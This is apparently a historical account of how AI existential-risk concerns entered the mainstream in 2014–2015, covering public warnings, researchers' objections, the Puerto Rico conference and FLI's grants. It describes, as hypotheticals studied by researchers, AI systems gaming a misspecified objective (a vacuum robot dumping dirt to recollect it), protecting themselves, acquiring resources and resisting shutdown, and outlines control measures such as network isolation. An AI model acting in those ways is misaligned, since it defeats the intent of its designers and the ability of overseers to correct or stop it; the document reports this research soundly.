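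The newspaper put Hawking's name in the headline, though the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2014), in *Transcendence trailer*, guessed from the style and content that Tegmark had written the article. Its authors complained that hardly anyone did serious research on the problem outside four non-profit institutes: FHI, MIRI, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Tegmark had helped to found FLI. He, Hawking and Russell were also advisers to CSER, according to its *Complacency in the face of AI risk*. So the existing groups had won some famous supporters before Bostrom's book appeared.

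Musk was also worried before the book came out. He told CNBC that he had invested in the AI companies DeepMind and Vicarious to keep an eye on the field, not for the financial return (Weiss 2014, *Elon Musk*). He added that he saw "potentially a dangerous outcome", according to the transcript in *Elon Musk interested in AI safety*.

### Musk, Hawking, Gates and Altman

In August, Musk tweeted that *Superintelligence* was worth reading and that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) also quoted a second post, in which Musk hoped that humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. Newcomb (2014) reported in *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* that Musk posted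 these comments after reading the book. He also recommended James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over*, so Bostrom was not his only source. *Superintelligence* probably strengthened a worry he already had.

At MIT that October, Musk told students that AI was probably the biggest existential threat and that developing it was like summoning a demon. CSER reported in *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI* that he was increasingly inclined to favour some national and international regulation. He gave little argument for these views.

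Hawking gave his most famous warning when asked about his speech software, which used a basic form of AI to suggest his next word. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reports that he called such primitive systems very useful but said full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He said it would redesign itself ever faster, and humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. This is a brief version of the intelligence explosion argument, without Bostrom's argument about goals. Muehlhauser thought *Superintelligence* had strongly influenced Hawking's and Musk's comments that year, but Hawking had publicly endorsed much the same view before the book went on sale.

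A Reddit user asked Bill Gates how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be, Quartz reported in *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*. Gates expected machines to take over many jobs first, which would be good if people managed it well. He thought that a few decades later, machines would be intelligent enough to be a concern. He said he agreed with Musk and did not understand "why some people are not concerned". A week earlier, he had told an interviewer that he was not trying to stop AI or slow it down, according to Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015).

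In his Reddit answer, Gates expressed only a general concern and named Musk as someone he agreed with. He did not mention *Superintelligence*. MIRI's *An Astounding Year*, a July 2015 review of its progress, quotes the answer right after claiming that Musk, Gates and Altman "readily cite" the book. Gates did endorse the book elsewhere, according to the University of Oxford's *AI*, an official account of the influence of Bostrom's research.

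Altman, now head of OpenAI, was then president of Y Combinator, which funds start-ups. He gave the fullest argument of the four. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the subject. He thought an engineered virus was a more certain danger but much less likely to kill everyone. He illustrated Bostrom's argument about instrumental goals by noting that people wash their hands without bearing any ill will towards bacteria. He also claimed that progress in machine intelligence was "double exponential", a much stronger claim than MIRI's. Three months earlier, Muehlhauser had denied that MIRI's case depended on even exponential progress.

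Altman's second post, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, proposed that governments look for groups close to building superhuman machine intelligence and that companies regularly show regulators what their systems could do. Beyond a certain point, developers would have to work on computers with no network connection and get human approval for each round of self-improvement. Altman doubted that these safeguards would stop anything except accidents. He also wanted a lot of funding for safety research. He thanked Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and the AI researcher Dario Amodei for reading drafts, so he was in contact with effective altruists while writing.

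### Russell's argument

In November 2014 Edge.org, a website where scientists and writers debate ideas, published *The Myth Of AI*, a long talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (Lanier, 2014). The site's editor, John Brockman, said Lanier was reacting to news reports about Musk and Hawking. The report he cited was from June, before Bostrom's book came out, though he also credited the book with informing the debate. Brockman invited others to respond, and Russell did so later than most, in "Of Myths and Moonshine".

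Russell argued that the danger comes from machines making very good decisions in pursuit of the wrong objective, not from their becoming conscious or malicious. AI researchers normally design a system to choose the actions it expects will best achieve an objective that a person has specified. That objective may not match human values, which are very hard to define. Like Bostrom, Russell expected a sufficiently capable system to protect itself and acquire resources.

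He gave a mathematical reason why a small omission can matter. If the outcome depends on *n* variables but the objective includes only *k* of them, the system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. For example, imagine a program that divides 100 hectares between wheat and forest, with the objective of growing as much wheat as possible. It will plant all 100 hectares with wheat, however much people value the forest, because the objective doesn't include forest. A better program would only find this extreme solution more reliably.

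Russell's argument differed from Musk's warnings because other AI researchers could check it. He used their own standard account of what an AI system does and traced the problem to their field's ordinary aim of building systems that make better decisions. He wanted researchers to change that aim and build systems "provably aligned with human values". This would be difficult because a proof would need a mathematical statement of what people value, and people disagree about that. But his proposal gave researchers something to work on. In a 2015 Edge essay, he suggested inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what someone is trying to achieve by watching how they behave. He argued that household robots and self-driving cars would need this kind of research anyway.

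Russell cited Bostrom and Steve Omohundro, but *Superintelligence* had not introduced him to the problem. The 2009 edition of the standard textbook he co-wrote already described an intelligence explosion and cited Yudkowsky. Karnofsky had been looking for recognised experts who took MIRI's concerns seriously, and Russell had done so, at least in part, since before the 2012 critique.

DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis had voiced a milder concern. He made an AI ethics board a condition of selling the company to Google. He described AI as a neutral technology that people could use for good or bad, which is more a worry about misuse than about machines with the wrong goals.

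### The researchers who disagreed

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose former company iRobot made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, told everyone to relax in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). He argued that deep learning, the technique behind most recent advances, could pick out pictures of cats but gave a machine no understanding of what a cat is and no intentions of its own. A Roomba cannot tell a person from a chair, whereas a malevolent AI would need to understand people well enough to outwit them. Brooks did not think faster computers would produce that understanding. People had flown aircraft for over a century before engineers got one to land on a branch like a bird, and that took new mathematics as well as computing power.

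Brooks thought dangerous AI was probably centuries away and that worrying about it was "pure fear mongering". He cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions about human-level AI, which found that experts' predictions were no different from other people's. He concluded that nobody knows when it will arrive, which left him little basis for saying centuries. Russell replied with an episode from nuclear physics. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This one well-chosen example shows that an expert's confidence can be a poor guide, though not that AI was near. Brooks's view of deep learning has also held up poorly, since language models built with it can now produce detailed explanations of how a cat differs from a dog.

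Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, thought the alarm confused intelligence with autonomy. In an article partly reprinted in The Dragon's Tales' *Time to Talk Intelligently About AI* (2014), he compared fearing that AI will pursue its own purposes to fearing that a calculator will start doing its own sums. IBM's Watson had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but had no desire to compete again. Etzioni's distinction is close to the one Karnofsky drew between tools and agents. But Bostrom's argument requires only that a machine act on a purpose somebody gave it.

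Etzioni also wrote that full AI within 25 years was far less likely than an asteroid annihilating humanity. Impacts like the one that killed the dinosaurs happen about once every 100 million years, so his claim, taken literally, put the chance below one in four million. Muehlhauser cited a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists, whose median estimates were a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2024 and a 50% chance by 2050. The forum post *Etzioni: AI will empower us, not exterminate us* pointed out that Etzioni had co-written a well-known paper on long-term AI safety in 1994.

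Andrew Ng had taught AI at Stanford and built AI systems at Google before joining the Chinese search company Baidu. In a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. It might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but he did not know how to work on it productively now. He was more worried about AI's effect on jobs. He also noted that translation programs had processed far more text than any person could read and still translated worse than people, so he thought human-level AI would need very different algorithms.

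Ng's objection mattered most for choosing between causes because it was about tractability, like the one Karnofsky had raised with Tallinn in 2011. Muehlhauser answered that making advanced AI safe might take several decades of preparation and that only a handful of people had started. This is a good reason to begin early if early work helps, which Ng doubted. Russell had a better answer, since research on teaching human values to household robots would be useful even if superintelligence never came.

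Lanier complained instead that "AI" was a myth with religious overtones, and that it hid the people whose work made the technology possible. Translation programs, for instance, depended on examples from millions of human translators who weren't paid for them. He also thought the supposed danger was a distraction. If cheap drones are killing people, he argued, it makes little difference whether terrorists or an AI system are directing them, so governments should control the drones. In MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014), Muehlhauser replied that this was like crediting humanity's dominance to its muscles instead of its intelligence. Lanier's advice makes sense for a known weapon, but it helps less against a system that can look for other means when people block the first.

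Muehlhauser also answered several other contributors. The psychologist Steven Pinker asked why intelligent robots would want to depose their masters, arguing that such ambition is a product of human evolution. Muehlhauser replied that Pinker had accepted Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, and that the worry was about instrumental goals rather than ambition, so it applied even to a machine whose only goal was to calculate more digits of pi. The writer Kevin Kelly remarked that AI had not yet made a decision its creators regretted. In response, Muehlhauser cited the trading algorithms that had nearly bankrupted the firm Knight Capital.

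### Press coverage and the fear of backlash

Journalists often compared the warnings to films. AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) likened Hawking's scenario to the *Terminator* series, and Weiss's headline on the CNBC interview did the same for Musk, who had mentioned the films himself. Even Wei, a sympathetic blogger, titled his post about the four scientists' article *We should take Skynet seriously*, after the villainous computer network in those films. Motherboard contrasted Musk and Hawking with Brooks and called Brooks's article an "internet suplex", a wrestling throw. Some coverage was more balanced. The BBC, for example, followed Hawking's warning with the view of Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who expected people to stay in charge for a long time.

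This coverage probably made the disagreement look wider than it was. Brooks and Ng argued against the idea of "evil" AI, and Etzioni against the idea of AI with a will of its own, but neither Russell nor Bostrom had predicted either. The critics' doubts about timing, however, were a real disagreement.

Researchers also had practical reasons to dislike the alarm. Etzioni warned that constraining AI out of unjustified fear could prevent advances that would save lives, according to UW CSE's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014). Lanier worried about hype in general, because inflated promises had repeatedly led to "AI winters", when funding dried up, start-ups failed and researchers lost their careers.

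The talk of regulation gave such fears some basis. Russell wrote in November that nobody in the field was calling for regulation of basic research, which he thought both infeasible and misdirected. But Musk, from outside the field, had already suggested regulatory oversight of AI, and the following March Altman published detailed proposals for rules that would slow innovation as little as possible. The trade publication Dataconomy covered his proposals in *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015).

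## What happened at the 2015 Puerto Rico conference?

From 2 to 5 January 2015, FLI held a conference called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges" at a resort in San Juan, Puerto Rico. About 80 people attended, including Musk, Bostrom, all three founders of DeepMind, several MIRI researchers and the presidents of two of AI's main scientific bodies. On 11 January FLI published an open letter asking for more research on making AI beneficial, and most of the attendees signed it early.

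### FLI and its invitation

FLI was less than a year old. Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute* dates its founding to March 2014 and lists five founders: Tegmark; his wife Meia Chita-Tegmark, who researched developmental psychology; the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre; Viktoriya Krakovna, then a Harvard doctoral student in statistics; and Tallinn, who had debated Karnofsky in 2011. SuperSummary's study guide to Tegmark's 2017 book *Life 3.0* reports that they set out to practise "technological stewardship" and to avoid catastrophes such as nuclear war and misdirected AI. Tallinn and the physicist Frank Wilczek were among the speakers at FLI's launch event at MIT on 24 May 2014, according to FLI (2014).

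FLI was new and run by volunteers, which might have made it hard to attract leading researchers, but it recruited some of them to help plan the meeting. FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists a scientific organising committee of 11 people, nine of whom worked in AI. The nine included Russell and his textbook co-author Peter Norvig, who was Google's director of research, as well as Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and DeepMind's three founders. The other two members were Tegmark and the MIT economist Erik Brynjolfsson. The committee probably made the invitation harder to dismiss for researchers who would have ignored one from MIRI.

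FLI credits Tallinn, CSER and itself with funding and organisational support. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran CSER, wrote more specifically in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that Tallinn had funded the conference. An earlier version of his article, on the website of the Cambridge research centre CRASSH, names CSER as a co-organiser. Tallinn had co-founded both FLI and CSER and also gave money to MIRI and FHI, so he had backed all four of the groups at the meeting that worked mainly on existential risk.

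To encourage candid discussion, FLI admitted no journalists and promised not to share anyone's talks or statements without their permission. It called this the Chatham House rule, though that rule normally lets people repeat what they heard at a meeting as long as they don't reveal who said it. After months of *Terminator* headlines, a researcher who admitted to being worried, or who called the worry silly, could easily have ended up in the headlines too. Most speakers later posted their talks, according to FLI's *AI conference* (2015), so the prepared remarks are much better known than the arguments that followed them.

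### Who came

FLI's attendee list, *The Future of AI* (2015), contains 77 short biographies. The caption to the group photograph names seven more people, including the writer Sam Harris and Tesla co-founder JB Straubel. Horvitz and Norvig helped organise the conference, but neither appears in the list or the photograph. The table sorts the 77 listed people by their main role, though several fit more than one row.

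| Main role | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers in AI and related fields | 20 | Stuart Russell, Tom Dietterich, Francesca Rossi, Richard Sutton |
| Members of groups working on existential risk | 20 | Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Jaan Tallinn, Max Tegmark |
| Staff of Google, DeepMind and the AI company Vicarious | 13 | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Ilya Sutskever, Dileep George |
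| Specialists in law and ethics | 6 | Ryan Calo, David Vladeck, Wendell Wallach |
| Economists and business researchers | 5 | Erik Brynjolfsson, Andrew McAfee, Robin Hanson |
| Others, including investors and physicists | 13 | Elon Musk, Luke Nosek, Howie Lempel |

The university researchers were unusually eminent. Dietterich was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's leading scientific society, and Rossi was president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). Tom Mitchell had written a standard textbook on machine learning, and Sutton had written one on reinforcement learning. Four of the 20 university researchers were graduate students, among them Paul Christiano. Google and DeepMind sent at least 11 people, including Google's general counsel.

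Of the 20 people from existential-risk groups, six came from FHI, six from FLI, five from MIRI and three from CSER, counting Tallinn only under CSER. Effective altruists also saw the conference firsthand. Toby Ord of FHI had founded Giving What We Can, and Lempel was investigating global catastrophic risks for GiveWell and the Open Philanthropy Project.

Brooks, Etzioni, Ng and Lanier, the best-known critics, appear in neither the list nor the photograph. All four had publicly dismissed fears about superintelligence or soon would. The list shows only who came, so FLI may have invited some of them. About a quarter of those who did come belonged to organisations that existed largely to reduce risks of this kind.

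### The programme

After a morning of overview talks, the conference had four sessions of about three hours each. Two covered issues that were already pressing, the economy and the law, and the others covered human-level AI and what might follow it. In a typical session, a few people gave 20-minute talks and then joined a panel. On the first two days, participants had more than two hours after lunch for small-group discussions on the beach.

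The overview speakers on Saturday were Calo, Brynjolfsson, Sutton and Russell. According to FLI's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, the audience laughed loudly during Russell's talk when he mentioned the belief that only luddites who know little about AI worry about it. The afternoon session was about how to gain the economic benefits of AI without harming workers. The Future of Humanity Institute reported that Michael Osborne of Oxford presented his research with Carl Frey on automation and employment.

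On Sunday morning Hassabis, George and Mitchell discussed how and when researchers might create human-level AI. The organisers asked everyone to save questions about machines' goals for the afternoon session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Its speakers were Bostrom, Tallinn, Musk and the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman.

Bostrom's talk, "The Road Ahead", was about research on making superintelligence safe. Tallinn described how he had come to the subject and said he had used his reputation as a Skype engineer to argue for AI safety to audiences around the world, which he had found "a fairly uphill battle". His luck changed when he met the philosopher Huw Price. Price later wrote about sharing a taxi in Copenhagen with Tallinn, who thought an AI accident was as likely to kill him as heart disease or cancer. The two went on to found CSER with the astronomer Martin Rees.

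Musk's appearance attracted the most attention afterwards. McMillan (2015), in the *Wired* article *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World’s Brightest Minds*, called it remarkable for someone so famous to address a conference on AI ethics, long a subject for obscure academics. McMillan added that AI posed more immediate threats than an apocalypse.

The four named panellists in this session were Yudkowsky, Legg, Murray Shanahan and the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge. All of them had taken the idea of superhuman machines seriously for some time. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on theoretical models of superintelligent machines, Shanahan had just finished a book called *The Technological Singularity*, and Vinge had popularised the singularity in a 1993 essay. Hanson, the most obvious opponent of a fast takeoff, had called the premise of Bostrom's book false. He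 was on the economics panel instead, though he could still have objected from the floor.

Monday's session was about law and ethics. According to the programme, if self-driving cars halved the 32,000 annual deaths on American roads, their makers would get 16,000 lawsuits rather than thanks for the lives saved.

FLI also polled the AI researchers at the conference. Their median estimate for when human-level AI would be at least 50% likely was 2045, though some guessed hundreds of years or more. FLI's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* adds that most expected it before 2060. The survey of highly cited AI scientists that Muehlhauser had used in his reply to Etzioni gave 2050, so the researchers at the meeting expected human-level AI only slightly sooner than the surveyed scientists did. FLI did not report how many people answered, and a poll at an invitation-only meeting can't show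 what AI researchers in general believed.

### The open letter

FLI released its letter on 11 January. Russell, Tegmark and FHI's Daniel Dewey had written the first draft, which circulated at the conference, according to an entry about Sandberg's activities on the website of the Future of Humanity Institute (2015). The letter, FLI's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is four paragraphs long. It lists recent successes in speech recognition, translation and self-driving vehicles, and explains that once a technology is commercially valuable, even a small improvement is worth a great deal of money, which attracts more investment and speeds up research. It suggests that AI might help end disease and poverty. Because progress is steady, it calls for research on making AI "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable, and sums up the aim as "our AI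 systems must do what we want them to do".

The letter is strikingly mild. It does not contain the words "risk", "danger", "safety" or "superintelligence", and the closest it comes to a warning is the phrase "potential pitfalls". It also contains no forecast of when human-level AI will arrive and no call for regulation. Its signatories included Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek, who had written eight months earlier that creating AI might be the last big event in human history.

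Sandberg (2015), in *Artificial intelligence*, acknowledged that the request might seem odd, since nobody in their right mind would want AI not to be beneficial. Because the request was so bland, people who disagreed about superintelligence could sign the same text, including researchers who had disliked the talk of demons and killer robots. A signature is therefore weak evidence of whether the signatory believed in AI risk.

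Some journalists read more into the letter. Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, listed coverage by the BBC, CNBC, the *Independent* and others. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* described the letter as addressing concerns about AI "developing beyond human control", a phrase not used in the letter.

CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported over 70 signatories on the day of the letter's release. CIO soon reported more than 1,000, and FHI more than 5,000 early in the year. *AI Magazine* reprinted the letter in its winter 2015 issue as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) and put the number at nearly 7,000. A paper of the same title by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) put it at over 8,000 by February 2016, and FLI's website now shows 11,251. These totals are a poor measure of expert opinion,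 because the signatories included students, filmmakers, futurists and journalists. They are also easy to confuse with the signature counts for FLI's July 2015 open letter, which called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, a more specific demand than anything in the January letter.

The earliest signatories are more informative. *AI Magazine* printed roughly 110 of their names, including 65 of the 77 people on the attendee list. Those 65 include all 20 people from the existential-risk groups, 19 of the 20 university researchers, and 10 of the 13 people from Google, DeepMind and Vicarious. Sutton is the missing university researcher, and Hanson and McAfee are also missing, although any of the three may have signed later.

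Many early signatories had not been in Puerto Rico, including Norvig, Horvitz, and the three best-known pioneers of deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Karnofsky had complained in 2012 that MIRI lacked impressive endorsements. Now some of the most respected people in AI had publicly supported research on keeping AI beneficial, but they had not endorsed MIRI's claim that catastrophe was likely without it.

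### The research priorities document

The letter came with a much longer document of the same name, which describes the proposed research. According to a footnote in the version of 23 January, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), the three of them wrote the initial draft and many of the participants commented on it. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the conference had "resulted in" these priorities, but the work had probably begun earlier. The document cites a website that they consulted on 27 November 2014, five weeks before the meeting. It also cites several papers from a series on MIRI's technical agenda, which MIRI had written in preparation for the conference. The participants seem to have discussed and improved an existing draft.

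About half of the document covers near-term problems, including which jobs machines would take first, whether governments should support people who lost work, who should pay when a self-driving car crashes, and how to protect privacy. It also covers whether autonomous weapons could comply with humanitarian law and whether a ban on them could work. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots noticed these questions, which may have added to the confusion between the two letters.

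The technical part covers four ways an AI system might fail, first in present systems and then in much more capable ones.

| Problem | Question | For present systems | For much more capable systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Did I build the system right? | Proving that a car's software meets its specification | Proving facts about a system that rewrites itself |
| Validity | Did I build the right system? | Giving a cleaning robot the right objective | Teaching a system what people value |
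| Security | Can anyone tamper with it? | Keeping out hackers | Containing a system that might itself be the attacker |
| Control | Can I fix it if I built it wrong? | Handing a car back to its driver | Building a system that accepts being switched off |

Verification, which checks that a system meets its formal requirements, is easy to confuse with validity, which concerns whether those requirements are the right ones. A typical mathematical guarantee about software has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". However good the proof, the guarantee is useless if φ is false in the real world or ψ is the wrong requirement. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can empty its own container, its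 best plan is to dump the dirt on the floor and collect it again. With 10 grams of dirt, it could "clean up" a kilogram in 100 rounds without making the room any cleaner. The designer should have asked for a clean floor. No proof can show that ψ is the right requirement, because nobody has a mathematical definition of "beneficial" to compare it with.

More capable systems make each problem harder. A system that improves itself would ideally prove that its new version was safe before switching to it, but Gödel's incompleteness theorems prevent a sufficiently powerful formal system from establishing, in the obvious way, that a similar system is reliable. People also could not easily write down everything they care about, since nobody could come close to translating even a body of law into a mathematical objective. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" suggested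 inverse reinforcement learning, the approach Russell favoured.

In its section on control, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" repeated Bostrom's argument about instrumental goals and recommended research on "corrigible" systems, which do not resist when people try to shut them down or change them. Corrigibility was one of MIRI's own research topics. Unlike the letter, the document contained much of the case that Bostrom and MIRI had been making. It put that case in the language of computer science and also covered questions about privacy and car insurance.

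"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" argued for a modest investment in safety research without trying to show that the problem was urgent. It said that few researchers would confidently call the chance of human-level AI negligible, and that a non-negligible chance was enough to justify the investment, just as people insure their homes against fire. If a $300,000 house has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down each year, the average loss is $300 a year, and insurance for slightly more than that may be sensible. But insurers know how often houses burn, and they pay when one does. Nobody had comparable figures for AI, and safety research might achieve nothing. The comparison therefore supports the importance of the problem better than its tractability, which Karnofsky and Ng had both doubted. The paper's list of specific research questions answered that doubt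 more usefully, because other researchers could judge whether they could make progress on each one.

They also quoted a sceptical subgroup of an AAAI panel on the long-term future of AI, which Horvitz and Selman had led in 2008 and 2009. The subgroup reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", but its members shared a sense that more research on understanding and verifying complex systems would be valuable.

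### Did the participants reach a consensus?

Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher who became its executive director later that year, gave the most enthusiastic account. In his July 2015 review of the year for MIRI, he recalled arriving expecting to answer objections to the idea that superintelligent machines pose a serious risk. Instead he found "a rapidly-formed consensus that many challenges lie ahead" and a shared wish to work on them. He thought people might one day see the conference as the birthplace of the field of AI alignment. MIRI was starting a fundraiser the day after the review came out, so he had a reason to stress how much had changed.

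Ó hÉigeartaigh was more cautious, writing only that this "may" be a pivotal moment. He spent most of his article on jobs, legal liability, weapons and systems too complex to understand, and he thought human-level AI was at least decades and possibly centuries away. Dewey, quoted in the Oxford Martin School's *Ensuring artificial intelligence benefits humanity*, was excited to see FHI's kind of research gain attention and acceptance among AI researchers. All three worked for groups that had long wanted this to happen. Doubters' remarks would have been harder to report, because FLI's rule required the speaker's permission.

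The consensus Soares described was weak. Almost anyone could agree that "many challenges lie ahead", including people who thought superintelligence was centuries off. The letter mentions a "broad consensus" only about AI's steady progress and its growing effect on society. Etzioni signed it early, although he thought full AI was very unlikely within 25 years. In November 2015, the New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* reported that he had called the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex". It also quoted Lanier, who refused to treat the subject as a debate and said it was "really about religion".

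The agreement wasn't entirely new. Six years earlier, the AAAI panel had expressed doubt about an intelligence explosion but supported more research, and both its leaders were on the Puerto Rico organising committee. FLI's *What AI researchers say about risks from AI* (2015) quotes a joke about how little the two sides differed. The sceptics thought a couple of bright people should start on the problem but nobody should panic, while the believers thought nobody should panic but a couple of bright people should start on the problem. The joke fairly describes what each side wanted done in 2015, but it leaves out how likely each side thought a catastrophe was.

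The meeting did bring some people closer together. By July both Russell and Selman had become research advisers to MIRI, which would have been surprising for such prominent academics in 2012. Within two weeks of the conference, Musk had promised FLI $10 million for research. Soares also pointed to AAAI's first workshop on safety and ethics, though its organisers had probably planned it before the conference, because the priorities document of 23 January already cites a paper written for it.

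## What did Elon Musk's $10 million and the research grants pay for?

In July 2015, FLI chose 37 projects from nearly 300 applications to share the first part of the $10 million Musk had promised. The Open Philanthropy Project added $1,186,000 so that FLI could fund more of them. About 60% of the money went to technical research, and most of the rest went to work on policy, law and economics. In December 2015, Musk co-founded OpenAI, and he later gave it $38 million.

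### The donation and the call for proposals

FLI announced the donation on 15 January 2015, four days after it published the open letter. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quotes Musk as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," and reports that he agreed with them. Musk read the letter more strongly than its mild text required. He had already been warning about AI for months, so the researchers' support probably explains the timing of his donation better than it explains his worry.

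Conn (2015), in *2015*, FLI's review of its year, recalls that Musk announced the donation at the end of the conference. If so, he decided to donate before the public saw the letter, but after spending time with the researchers who later signed it. On either account, the conference quickly led to the donation.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its request for grant proposals (RFP) on 22 January, according to its *Grants Timeline* (2015). This first round would distribute about $6 million. FLI's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) offered small teams between $100,000 and $500,000 for projects of up to three years, and up to $1.5 million for a research centre on AI policy.

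The request was more alarming than the open letter, and repeated the 2014 *Independent* article's warning that creating such AI might be the last big event in history. Projects had to make AI more robust or beneficial, not more capable. FLI gave priority to research that would still matter if AI became far more capable than it was then, but also accepted work on near-term problems whose solutions might be first steps. It wanted projects that ordinary funders, such as the US National Science Foundation (NSF), would probably reject as too speculative or too long-term.

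### How FLI chose the winners

Applicants had until 1 March to send a summary of 300 to 500 words, a draft budget and a CV. A panel screened these and invited the best applicants to write full proposals of up to 15 pages by 17 May. Outside experts reviewed the full proposals in confidence, and in late June a second panel ranked them and settled the budgets. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) reports 16 reviewers and $105 million in requests. About one applicant in eight won a grant, but FLI could offer less than 7% of the money requested.

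The Open Philanthropy Project followed the process closely from the start because it was considering adding money. Its technical adviser Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the first-round panel. He argued for 11 proposals that seemed likely to be rejected, and 10 advanced to the second round. Four of those won grants, the second panel rejected four, and the other two were either rejected or withdrawn. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) treats the four successes as a sign that his presence helped. The four grants would be better evidence if the update also gave the success rate of the other second-round proposals.

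By May, Open Philanthropy could see that $6 million would not cover all the promising applications. Musk had capped his contribution to the round and required FLI to spend it evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. The even spending made it hard to use all the money, because most applicants wanted the same amount each year and some wanted to finish early. For example, if FLI filled its budget with three-year projects and a single one-year project costing $300,000, it would spend the full $2 million in the first year but only $1.7 million in each of the next two. That would leave $600,000 unspent while good applicants went without.

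Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes two remedies. Howie Lempel of Open Philanthropy helped to lengthen about ten short projects to fit Musk's rule, and Open Philanthropy's own money could then pay for shorter projects. At the June meeting, Open Philanthropy settled on $1,186,000, the amount needed to fund every proposal in the panel's strongest group. Before this grant, about eight of the 37 winners had been below the cut-off. Divided among eight projects, the grant comes to roughly $148,000 each, almost exactly the average project award.

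The competition had been hurried, and this caused problems. FLI told finalists that a $250,000 proposal was much more likely to succeed than a $500,000 one, and a $100,000 proposal more likely still. It also limited overheads, the share a university takes for its running costs, to 15%. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of dropping out because the grants were too small for the effort of applying. They stayed in, but some strong proposals from leading institutions disappeared between the rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that this was partly why the winners included relatively little work on deep learning. In hindsight this was the most serious gap in the programme, since deep learning became the basis of today's language models.

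Open Philanthropy was candid about its relationship with FLI. FLI wanted Open Philanthropy's money and its help in judging the proposals, so FLI had a reason to make the applications sound good. When Lempel and Amodei read the first-round proposals, they found significantly fewer very strong ones than FLI's poll of its reviewers had led them to expect. Open Philanthropy's staff also had many personal ties to the applicants. Muehlhauser had moved from running MIRI to working for GiveWell, and his successor, Nate Soares, shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. Nick Beckstead, who helped make decisions about the grant, was a friend and former colleague of Daniel Dewey, who helped FLI run the competition.

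### What the projects set out to do

The awards listed in FLI's annual report include 32 research projects, a policy centre and four grants for conferences and education. This table shows some of them.

| Lead researcher | Award | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | $1,500,000 | A joint Oxford-Cambridge centre for AI policy |
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | $342,727 | Value alignment and moral reasoning |
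| Benja Fallenstein, MIRI | $250,000 | Aligning superintelligence with human interests |
| Owain Evans, Oxford | $227,212 | Learning what people value from how they behave |
| Thomas Dietterich, Oregon State | $200,000 | Making AI cautious in unexpected situations |
| Heather Roff, Denver | $136,918 | Human control of autonomous weapons |
| Michael Webb, Stanford | $76,318 | The economic transition to AI |
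| Paul Christiano, Berkeley | $50,000 | Human oversight without constant consultation |
| Katja Grace, MIRI | $49,310 | Forecasting AI progress |

Evans worked on a weakness in the approach that Russell favoured, in which a machine learns what people want by watching them. The usual algorithms assume that people always choose the best available way to get what they want. If a student wants to finish an essay but watches videos every evening for a week, such an algorithm will infer that she prefers the videos. According to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, Evans planned to write algorithms that allow for procrastination, impulsiveness and poor planning, and then to compare the results with people's own accounts of their preferences. He also wanted to know whether a machine could ever learn all human values this way.

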